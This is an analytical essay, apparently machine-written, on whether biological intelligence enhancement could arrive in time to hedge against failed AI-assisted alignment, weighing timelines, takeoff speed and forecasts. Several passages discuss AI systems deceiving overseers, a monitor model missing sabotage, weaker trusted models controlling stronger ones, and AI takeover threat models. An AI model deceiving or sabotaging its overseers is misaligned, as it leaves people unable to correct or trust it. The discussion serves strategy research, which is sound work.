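# Would human intelligence enhancement come too late in the worlds where AI-assisted alignment fails?

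## What the hedge is and why its timing matters

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct safe and consistent with what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Aligning a more capable system is the hard part. People can test a weaker system and correct the problems they find, but a more capable one might pass their tests while pursuing other goals, or resist correction, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out. If developers build a misaligned system that is capable enough, people will reach a deadline after which they can no longer stop or correct it.

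One widely discussed plan, AI-assisted alignment, is to have AI systems do much or most of the research needed to align their more capable successors. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of OpenAI's former superalignment team, which wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at enormous scale. If the plan succeeds, a company might train a model that does the work of a competent alignment researcher, have good grounds to trust it with that work, and run many thousands of copies. Within months, the copies would work out how to train and check a somewhat more capable model, and human staff would confirm what they could. The new model would then take over the research for the one after it, and the process would continue without failing at any step.

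Enhancement means raising human intelligence biologically. Generational enhancement does this by selecting or editing embryos or reproductive cells so that the resulting children grow up more intelligent. In the simplest form, a couple using in vitro fertilisation has several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple picks the one with the best genetic score. The gains are modest. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated them at about 4 IQ points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 24 for the best of a thousand. These estimates assume complete knowledge of the common genetic variants with additive effects.

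The bigger hope is iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory picks high-scoring embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs, crosses these to make new embryos, and repeats. Bostrom estimated that ten or more generations of selection might fit into a few years, and that the average person conceived this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human who has ever lived. When he wrote, scientists had produced fertile offspring from stem-cell-derived sperm and eggs in mice but not in people.

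In a scenario where enhancement succeeds, a clinic gets a strong method working and a few thousand couples use it. More than two decades later, a few hundred of the children have gone into alignment research, and they find a theory that no one before them had found. AI has improved in the meantime, but people can still correct it, so developers can still build on the theory. Enhancing adults with gene therapy or brain implants could avoid the wait for children to mature, though Bostrom expected it to be harder to achieve and to have weaker effects.

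### What makes something a hedge

Someone can favour funding enhancement as a backup in case AI-assisted alignment fails, without expecting it to outperform AI assistance. An investment made for that reason is a hedge, and its worth depends on how it performs when the main plan fails rather than on average.

Suppose a house by a river has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, and an insurance policy pays $100,000 if it does. The local insurer is solvent in 95 years out of 100, but all its customers live in the same valley, so a flood ruins the insurer too, and it can pay in only one flood year in five. Its policy is therefore worth $400 a year, not the $1,900 a householder would calculate from the 95 percent figure. An insurer three hundred miles away is solvent in only 90 years out of 100, but a flood doesn't change those odds, so its policy is worth $1,800 a year and is the better hedge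 despite the company's worse overall record.

For enhancement, the flood is the failure of AI assistance, and solvency is having enough time: enhanced people must grow up and do their research before the deadline. The usual complaint against enhancement is the timing objection, the claim that advanced AI will arrive before enhanced children are old enough to help. People tend to argue about that claim across all possible futures at once. The buyer of a hedge should care about it only in the futures where AI assistance fails, so two probabilities need comparing:

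- P(enough time), the chance across all futures that enhanced researchers finish before the deadline;
- P(enough time | AI assistance fails), the same chance counting only the futures where AI assistance fails.

In an example with invented numbers, 40 of 100 equally likely futures leave enough time for enhancement, and AI assistance fails in 50. If 20 of those 50 leave enough time, the probability of enough time is 40 percent both overall and given failure. Failure is then unrelated to whether there is enough time, and a funder can rely on general forecasts of AI progress. If only 10 of the 50 leave enough time, the probability given failure is 20 percent, and general forecasts make the hedge look twice as likely to arrive in time as it is in the futures that need it. If 30 do, the probability given failure is 60 percent, and general forecasts understate the hedge's chance of arriving in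 time.

A lower second probability means that arguing from ordinary timeline forecasts overstates the case for the hedge. Even at twenty percent, the hedge might be well worth funding when the loss is this large.

Bayes' rule allows the same comparison to run the other way:

P(enough time | fails) ÷ P(enough time) = P(fails | enough time) ÷ P(fails)

So anyone unsure how much time there would be in the futures where AI assistance fails can ask instead whether it is less likely to fail when there is plenty of time. If it is, the hedge is worth less than the general forecast suggests, by the same proportion as the chance of failure falls. This question is often easier to think about because it depends on whether extra years help AI-assisted research succeed.

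### Timeline and takeoff

"Enough time" covers two different periods. The timeline is how long it is until AI can do the work of the best human researchers. The takeoff is the passage from that level to AI far beyond human ability, and it is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Bostrom made much the same distinction but with more extreme categories, in which a fast takeoff lasted minutes to days and a slow one decades or centuries. He pointed out that someone might expect a takeoff to be a very long way off and still expect it to be very quick once it began. In an undated paper on his website, he said he did not know whether human-level AI was a couple of decades or centuries away, but thought the step beyond it would probably go much faster.

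The time available to an enhanced child is the whole timeline plus any part of the takeoff before the deadline. That gives four combinations.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | The deadline comes within a few years. Children conceived today are still small. | AI matches the best researchers soon, but people may keep the ability to correct it for a long time. Children conceived today might grow up during the takeoff. |
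| **Long timeline** | Enhanced people may be adults before AI reaches the level of the best researchers. They have to finish before the takeoff, because it leaves them almost no time. | Enhanced people have the most room, and may work alongside capable AI for years. |

A short AI timeline can still be followed by a slow takeoff, so a forecast that AI will match the best researchers in three years doesn't by itself show that a plan beginning with embryos would come too late. The plan could be in time only if takeoff were very slow, with decades between AI reaching that level and the deadline.

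Takeoff speed also affects the main plan. A slow takeoff gives developers longer to use AI systems as researchers, catch mistakes and try again. A fast one may leave AI-assisted alignment too little time to work, and it leaves enhanced children even less. This is a reason to suspect that P(enough time | AI assistance fails) is the lower of the two probabilities. It is not decisive, because AI assistance might also fail for reasons that have little to do with speed, such as the difficulty of the problem.

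### Whether any payoff requires restraint

People might also gain time through restraint, which is the deliberate slowing, pausing or halting of frontier AI development by companies, states or treaty. Nobody doubts that a long halt would give enhanced children more years, but the claim that the hedge cannot work without restraint is disputed. That claim means that P(enough time | AI assistance fails, no restraint) is zero, or too small to matter.

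If enhancement can arrive in time only when people choose to restrain AI development, it is just one part of a hedge. Its chance of working can be no higher than the chance of sufficiently long restraint in the futures where AI assistance fails. If that chance is 1 in 20, no amount of spending on embryo research will raise the hedge's chance of working above 1 in 20, and a funder has to ask whether the next dollar should go to restraint instead. But if technical obstacles or a very slow takeoff would provide enough time in some of those futures without deliberate restraint, enhancement would have some value of its own, and restraint would add to it.

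Carlsmith comes close to making the stronger claim. He describes two future sources of labour that could help with alignment, more advanced AI and what he calls enhanced human labour. He describes the strategy of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, as a global pause followed by enhanced human labour. He adds that such a pause "could well be necessary", since some forms of enhancement might take a long time to develop. However, his category of enhanced human labour is broader than biological enhancement. It includes whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain that could run fast and in many copies.

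### From early proposals to the present debate

The idea that smarter people might come before advanced AI or guide it predates the dispute about timing. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing that technique in its current form in 2009. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) introduced a preprint by Shulman and Bostrom and commented on what it meant for AI. MIRI suggested that if general AI came this century, iterated embryo selection might be the only way besides brain emulation to amplify intelligence enough to change the odds of "Friendly AI" (roughly what people now call aligned AI) arriving before unfriendly AI.

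MIRI could not tell whether enhancing human intelligence would raise or lower the odds of AI going well. A smarter humanity might be wiser about AI, but work on building general AI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it friendly, so many new geniuses might speed up the first more than the second. MIRI's reasoning did not involve the years a child takes to grow up.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (preprint, *Global Policy*, February 2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, with large effects possible over several generations. They thought sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow much larger changes. Fifty years is long enough for a generation to grow up, but it is a long time to wait if the aim is to get ahead of AI.

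*Superintelligence*, published the same year, contains the most explicit early treatment of the delay. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten to build up significant use, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to become productive. That totals 35 to 45 years, or 2049 to 2059 counting from 2014. He concluded that genetic enhancement was unlikely to have a significant impact on society before the middle of the century. A hedge needs some hundreds of exceptional researchers rather than a changed society, so it could skip most of the ten years for uptake. But Bostrom warned that stem-cell-derived sperm and eggs might take much longer to reach the clinic. He also recognized that the role of enhancement depended on AI timing, writing that enhanced cohorts would play a growing role especially if machine intelligence were delayed beyond mid-century.

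When he turned to alignment, which he called the control problem, he left the lag out of his argument. He worried, as MIRI had, that smarter people would also build AI sooner. He answered that a shorter wait does no harm if faster thinking is the only reason for it, because the same intellectual work still gets done. He also argued that enhancement should favour alignment, because building AI can proceed largely by experiment, whereas the control problem needs foresight and theory, where extra time is a poor substitute for extra ability. He tentatively concluded that enhancement was desirable. The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that the enhanced people exist early enough to do the thinking.

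Bostrom made the case to a general audience in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also from 2014, in The Conversation. He wrote that enhancing humanity first was perhaps the most attractive path, even if it led machines to overtake people somewhat earlier. The same article cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Combined with the mid-century date in his book, that estimate gave roughly even odds that a substantial enhanced generation would be at work before human-level AI arrived. He did not mention the lag in the article.

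In October 2014, a commenter on *SRG 4*, a session of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, proposed studying how efficiently money could speed up iterated embryo selection. The commenter thought the technique might produce people able to solve problems such as existential risk, "assuming we last long enough for them to mature, of course". But the commenter also thought that funds for AI risk were then too scarce to divert.

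Much more now depends on that assumption. Carlsmith quotes a January 2024 strategy update in which MIRI reported the view of its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought humanity should enhance its cognition first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Their example was uploading, or brain emulation, which, unlike generational enhancement, does not require waiting for a child to grow up.

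Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, defended the wider project in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, writing as tsvibt. He argued that brainpower matters most for problems that allow only one attempt, where people cannot learn by failing, and that building a safe general AI is one of them. The essay gives reasons to expect that smarter people would lower the risk from AI. A worry from 2013 is that more smart people would mean more people building dangerous AI, and the essay leaves most of its reply to possible later parts. On timing, he says Yudkowsky hopes that very smart people would solve alignment once somebody had already delayed general AI for a while, and he describes even that delay as unstable.

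## The case that enhancement comes too late where AI help fails

The simplest timing objection is that enhanced children wouldn't grow up soon enough to help. If a couple conceived a strongly enhanced child in December 2026, the child would be born around September 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. Bostrom allowed twenty to twenty-five years for enhanced children to become productive, which here means 2047 to 2052. No clinic can offer the strong methods yet, so the real dates would be later. If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, the oldest enhanced people will therefore be in school or barely starting on research. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI is that close, but the objection still applies for anyone who thinks it is.

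The stronger version of the argument considers only the futures where AI-assisted alignment fails. A fast takeoff can cause that failure and also shorten the time available for enhancement, so learning that AI assistance had failed would be evidence that little time was left. Someone could therefore expect fairly slow AI progress overall and still conclude that enhancement would come too late in the futures where it is needed.

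### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match the best human researchers, partly because they define that milestone differently. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's most recent forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on that scenario, gives later dates as his personal estimates in *My AI Opinions* (2026). The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records at prediction), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's definition and median.

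| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Child conceived in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely during 2027 | Newborn |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | Newborn |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median of November 2030, as of mid-2026 | Aged 3 |
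| Alexander | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034, 75 percent by 2045 | Turns 7 in 2034 and 18 in 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 | Turns 23 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Alexander likewise assumes no international pause and no catastrophe such as nuclear war. Both forecasts are useful here because the dispute is over whether enhancement could arrive in time without restraint on AI development.

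The main reason for the early dates is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that figure by November below 4 percent. Their simple extrapolations put the first event in the table between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

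The underlying evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR thought much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also wrote in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. By early 2026 it had pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought one member's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly, and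 the jump followed in November. This instability matters much less for enhancement than for most decisions about AI, because a child conceived now will be only seven in 2034, the latest of those dates.

Of the forecasts in the table, only the expert panel's median of 2050 gives an enhanced child time to reach adulthood before AI matches the best researchers, and even then the child would be about the age at which people begin a doctorate. That date may be too late. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Still, a median of 2050 leaves a lot of probability on later dates, and an 18-month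 track record is weak evidence about whether progress will hit an obstacle in the 2030s.

### How long the takeoff might last

Alexander estimates the length of two stretches of the takeoff, both starting when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The first, which he calls the superhuman gap, ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that it lasts less than one year, 50 percent less than four, and 75 percent less than ten.

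His basic argument is that in many domains AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is shorter. In chess and Go, it took AI only a few years to go from first beating a professional to beating all of them. AI that improves AI research could shorten the gap further, while a shortage of computing power or better-than-human training data could lengthen it.

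The second stretch ends at what Alexander calls the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This is close to the deadline defined above. He gives a 25 percent chance that this stretch lasts less than three years, 50 percent that it lasts less than ten and 75 percent that it lasts less than fifty, and calls the numbers a hand-wavy attempt to combine his other estimates. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. The child would then be about ten to fifteen years old.

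Across all futures, however, Alexander's estimates leave more time for enhancement than that scenario suggests. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI capable of most knowledge work arrives after 2045, and a 25 percent chance that the point of no return comes more than fifty years after such AI. If these are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one is true, and either would put the point of no return after 2045. Someone who shares these estimates can't dismiss enhancement using the simple version of the objection alone. But Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he wrote when its timelines were longer than those in *AI 2027*. The group's forecast has since returned to 2027.

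The sharpest recent criticism of the November forecast also concerns the length of the takeoff. The METR report persuaded the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, among others. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI, less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or bottlenecks might appear.

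Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but then grew uneasy about them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often grant that AI may come to excel at AI research, but argue that the next step will be slow because it needs data from other domains. METR's evidence doesn't cover that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. This seems right, and it weakens the case for a very fast takeoff. But a bottleneck that delayed superintelligence by five years would be much more likely to give AI-assisted alignment enough time than enhancement, which needs about twenty years.

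### Why failure would point to a short deadline

AI-assisted alignment has to happen after AI can make real progress on alignment and before the arrival of AI that people can no longer control. Alexander argues that if the dumbest AI that could solve the alignment problem comes before the kind that can bring about the point of no return, it can solve the problem for us. He thinks it might not need to be smarter than the top human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies to do what would amount to centuries of work.

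The length of the interval matters because AI systems will make mistakes, and some may deceive the people who rely on them. Suppose the model a company uses to monitor its other models has been overlooking a certain kind of sabotage. If the company has four years, it has time to find the problem, retrain the monitor, repeat the suspect experiments and discard any work that depended on them. Four months may be too short even to find the problem. Alexander, who is more optimistic about alignment than most people in the field, still estimates that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes.

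So failure is more likely when takeoff is fast, and a fast takeoff is more likely given failure. This alone does little to weaken the case for enhancement as a hedge. Cutting a takeoff from five years to six months brings the deadline forward by four and a half years, which is much less than the two decades an enhanced child needs to grow up. If AI didn't match the best researchers until 2060, enhanced people could be at work well before takeoff, however long it lasted. The objection must also show that fast takeoffs tend to come with short timelines.

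The fullest argument for that link is in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a "rough research note" from the research organisation Forethought. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, to help people who work on AI risk decide which timelines to plan for.

- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive systems, mainly through rapid improvements in software. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreements exist. People have only limited time to use controlled AI labour before superintelligence arrives.
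- **By the end of 2035.** Institutions have had most of a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above, perhaps with a brief slump in between. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case.
- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower again, and people might have substantial amounts of human-level AI labour to use while it lasts.

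Forethought gives two reasons for expecting slower takeoffs on longer timelines. First, once AI does the research, it could drive further AI progress through feedback loops, by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. AI will probably automate the faster loops first, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software, while a later one would depend more on chip production. Second, if each further gain in intelligence is difficult, expensive or slow to get, AI will take longer both to reach the human level and to move beyond it.

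The second reason seems more robust because it doesn't depend on the order in which industries automate. Both reasons allow for exceptions, and some people argue the opposite, that short timelines go with slower takeoffs.

Forethought then argues that faster takeoffs carry more risk of AI takeover. In its view, the most viable ways of preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The trusted models generate training signals for the stronger ones, monitor their behaviour, harden critical systems against attack and contribute to alignment research. These methods work less well if capabilities jump from one model to the next, because the trusted models lag too far behind the models they are supposed to check. A faster takeoff also gives officials and company leaders less time to react.

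Longer timelines help AI-assisted alignment in other ways. The world gets eight to eighteen more years of science, mathematics and philosophy than in the 2027 scenario, and more people work on the problem. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Forethought sees a strong argument in favor of shorter timelines, because today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, but it still thinks the overall risk is probably lower on longer timelines.

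Our hypothetical child is eight at the end of 2035 and 18 at the end of 2045. Even in the 2045 scenario, which Forethought calls a long timeline, enhanced researchers could contribute only if the takeoff lasted for years after 2045. A long takeoff after a long timeline is also the best case for AI assistance, because it would provide plenty of human-level AI labour, a larger safety field and more warning. So the futures that leave time for enhanced people to contribute are largely the ones in which AI-assisted alignment is most likely to have worked already.

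Forethought's ranking of where effort does the most good is consistent with this. It places the best opportunities for reducing takeover risk on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work more valuable toward the shorter end and funding toward the longer end. Forethought also says that outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. The same concern applies more strongly to enhancement, which takes far longer than student outreach to produce results.

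Two contributors to the note also made separate rough guesses at how good the future would be if people avoided AI takeover on each timeline, by multiplying the chances of avoiding other disasters such as extreme concentration of power. Both rated 2035 highest, at 29 to 54 percent better than 2027 and 58 to 93 percent better than 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence on long timelines. They describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that the same exercise on another day could easily have come out differently. If the guesses are right, avoiding takeover on a 2045 timeline is worth only about half to two-thirds as much as avoiding it on a 2035 one, which further weakens the case for a hedge that takes effect late. The timing objection still depends on how much more often AI assistance fails on short timelines, which these guesses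 don't measure.

### How much the link could matter

Alexander's estimates for the point of no return divide the possible gaps into four equally likely groups: under 3 years, 3 to 10, 10 to 50, and over 50. Suppose AI assistance fails in 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent of these cases respectively. These failure rates are invented to reflect the idea that extra years help a lot. Given failure, the chance of a gap longer than ten years drops from 50 percent to 23 percent, and the chance of one longer than fifty years drops from 25 percent to 8 percent.

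Suppose instead that alignment is so hard that AI assistance fails in 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent of the cases. The chance of having more than ten years, given failure, is then 47 percent, close to the overall figure. The conditional objection is therefore strong only if more time would usually let AI assistance succeed.

Paul Christiano's recent warnings are a more direct form of the objection. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. If development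 continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip", though he hopes government intervention will make it lower. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

A week later, on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of AI takeover over that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. He spoke as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

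Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that follows once AI does the research. But he also thinks it quite likely that people would lose control at some point in a rapid explosion. On this view, AI-assisted alignment happens in the last months before the deadline. If it fails, nobody will be able to see the failure and then turn to enhancement, so enhanced researchers would need to have finished their work already.

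Unlike an ordinary timeline forecast, a takeover forecast covers both failure and timing, because a takeover within three years means that AI assistance failed and that the deadline came early. If Christiano's 50 percent estimate is right, then in 50 of 100 futures where development runs at full speed, AI takes over before a child conceived today is old enough for school. Even if AI assistance also failed in all of the other 50, and all of them left enough time, enhancement would arrive in time in only half of the failures. Under less generous assumptions, where AI assistance fails in 25 of the other 50 and 10 of those leave enough time, enhancement arrives in time in 10 of 75 failures, or about 13 percent.

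## The case that enough worlds leave time

The two writers who have argued most fully for enhancement as a hedge accept much of the timing objection. In an *FAQ* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concedes that generational enhancement would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came within 15 years. He uses AGI to mean AI that can learn and invent well enough to take over the world soon after someone builds it. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith, the pseudonymous co-founder of a gene-editing company, gives a more than 50 percent chance that AI takes over before the first strongly enhanced children grow up.

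GeneSmith still thinks the work is worth doing, because nobody has another backup plan if alignment fails. GeneSmith expects gene editing to make little strategic difference in most futures, but to become the most important technology in the world in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of them. In those futures, AGI takes a long time, or an AI disaster or a war delays superintelligence. The war could be, for example, one between the United States and China in which nobody can protect their chip factories.

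These figures imply a rough value for P(enough time | AI assistance fails) if we count every AI takeover as a failure and assume, generously, that AI assistance would also have failed in all of the 10 to 20 percent. If AI takes over first in 50 of 100 futures, enhancement arrives in time in 10 of 60 failures or 20 of 70, which is 17 to 29 percent. If AI takes over first in 70, the range is 13 to 22 percent. That is not far from the 13 percent calculated above from Christiano's much more alarming forecast. GeneSmith and the objectors may therefore disagree less about the odds than about whether they justify the cost, which GeneSmith puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for significant progress.

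### Doubts about confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen is more optimistic about time. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, an appeal for funds, he sees "a quite substantial chance that we'll have enough time". In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, posted as TsviBT (2023), he gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 percent chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that. His median was around 2075, when a child conceived now would be 48. He described the figures as little better than guesses.

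His reasoning is that general intelligence probably requires several major ideas about how minds work. Evolution found those ideas through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. More computing power doesn't produce more great thinkers, and extra researchers barely speed up insights that have to come one after another. Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, he thinks a forecast should spread its probability over many decades.

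Benson-Tilsen argues that the success of language models is weaker evidence against this than it looks. When an AI does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude that the AI is more general than they expected, but they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. On his account, models do well where human writing contains plenty of finished work to learn from. But mathematicians rarely write down their false starts and discarded ideas, so models learn the results of thinking much better than how to think. He points out that models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, and that they do poorly on truly new problems.

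He defended this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60 percent. Demski made several replies:

- Developers no longer rely only on human text. They also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the reasoning that works, so a model can learn methods that nobody wrote down.
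- Developers can keep trying. If a model has a weakness, they can build a test for it and train against the test, and a failed attempt costs them little.
- AI might not need much creativity to set off an intelligence explosion. If it does the routine work, human researchers have more time to come up with new ideas.

Benson-Tilsen objected most strongly to the last of these. He argued that the ideas that matter come perhaps once in a career, and that a researcher with ten times as much free time won't have ten times as many. He doubted that automation would much more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI, and gave the leading labs' current work a less than 4 percent chance of producing AGI by 2030.

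Events since then have favoured Demski. During the debate, even he said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argued that AI's advances in mathematics were generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, which fits Benson-Tilsen's account fairly well. The article reported only an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers, but a proof produced with AI followed in November 2026.

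Software shows a similar pattern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months to years, including some whose solutions they could not have found online. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could do that year, which already looked too conservative by early March. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, in early 2026 many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, after a year of scepticism about short timelines.

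Benson-Tilsen could still reply that a computer or an expert can check the answers to these tasks, and that METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic measures how fast a lab does its existing work, which he explicitly distinguished in the debate from progress toward AGI. These replies are consistent, but they make his account hard to test, because anything AI manages to do can be reclassified as something that never needed much general intelligence. A better test would be whether AI invents concepts that mathematicians then adopt and build on. Even if AI failed that test, the result would be only limited reassurance, since people might lose control of an AI that was superb at engineering, persuasion and strategy but poor at forming new concepts.

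His estimate of under 4 percent by 2030 now looks much too low. But his case for enhancement rests on a weaker claim, that nobody should be more than about 80 percent confident of AGI within 15 years, which is much easier to defend. Alexander's estimates, for example, leave a 25 percent chance that AI still can't do most knowledge work in 2045.

### Neglect, and playing to outs

Benson-Tilsen also argues that funders would neglect enhancement even if the consensus on timelines were right. If most funders believe that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and each ranks projects by that belief and funds only the top few, projects that would help within ten years get all the money. A project that would help in thirty years gets none, although the funders together might have wanted to give it a few percent. In the FAQ, he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working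 on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on speeding up human intelligence amplification.

A commenter on *broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that timelines are uncertain but thinks most people should still plan for short ones. The commenter argues that it's easier to design a project for a world that has changed little, and that riskier worlds usually offer more chance to make a difference. Forethought's ranking, which favours timelines of two to ten years for reducing takeover risk, also supports planning for short timelines. These are good reasons not to move most of the money for AI risk into enhancement. They are weaker reasons not to move a small share, because almost nobody works in the field, though that neglect doesn't shorten the time enhanced children would need to grow up.

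The other part of his strategy comes from card games. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and play as if one of them will come, because small gains are worthless if the player still loses. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are hardly any outs if AGI comes in five years, so more effort should go to futures that leave time for one to work. He counts enhancement as an out because he thinks alignment research is short of brainpower rather than money.

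This advice depends on which outs someone thinks exist. Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research and concluded that adding resources to it basically doesn't help at the moment. If he is right, money spent on short timelines is mostly wasted, and it makes sense to fund work for long timelines even if they are unlikely. Someone who gives AI-assisted alignment a 50% chance of working has a good out on short timelines and should put much more money there. A LessWrong curator with shorter AGI timelines than Benson-Tilsen found his argument basically correct, but made an exception for readers who think people today can meaningfully improve the outcome on very short timelines.

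### The 2022 model

In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen built a small model to estimate how much existential risk would fall if people got an enhancement method earlier. It has three parts:

- **A constant hazard rate.** In his main case, if AI has not ruined the world by the start of a year, there is a 5 percent chance that it does so during that year. The median date of ruin is then a little under 14 years away.
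- **Twenty years with no result.** After the method exists, there is no chance for two decades that enhanced people solve alignment.
- **Ten stages of research.** The enhanced researchers then have to complete ten stages in sequence. The length of each stage is random and averages two years, so the total follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution.

On average, the solution comes 40 years after the method. If the method takes five years to develop, the solution would come 45 years from now, in about 2071.

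At a 5 percent hazard rate, having the method in 5 years rather than 10 lowers the chance of ruin by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 5 years rather than 15 lowers it by 4.2 points. Having it in 10 years lowers the chance by 1.8 points compared with 15 years, and by 3.2 points compared with 20. At a 3 percent hazard rate, having it in 10 years rather than 15 lowers the chance by 3.1 points.

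Those are the benefits of speeding the plan up. A funder who wants a hedge also needs to know how likely the plan is to finish in time at all, which follows from the same assumptions:

P(in time) = (1 − h)^(s + 20) × [1 ÷ (1 + 2λ)]^10

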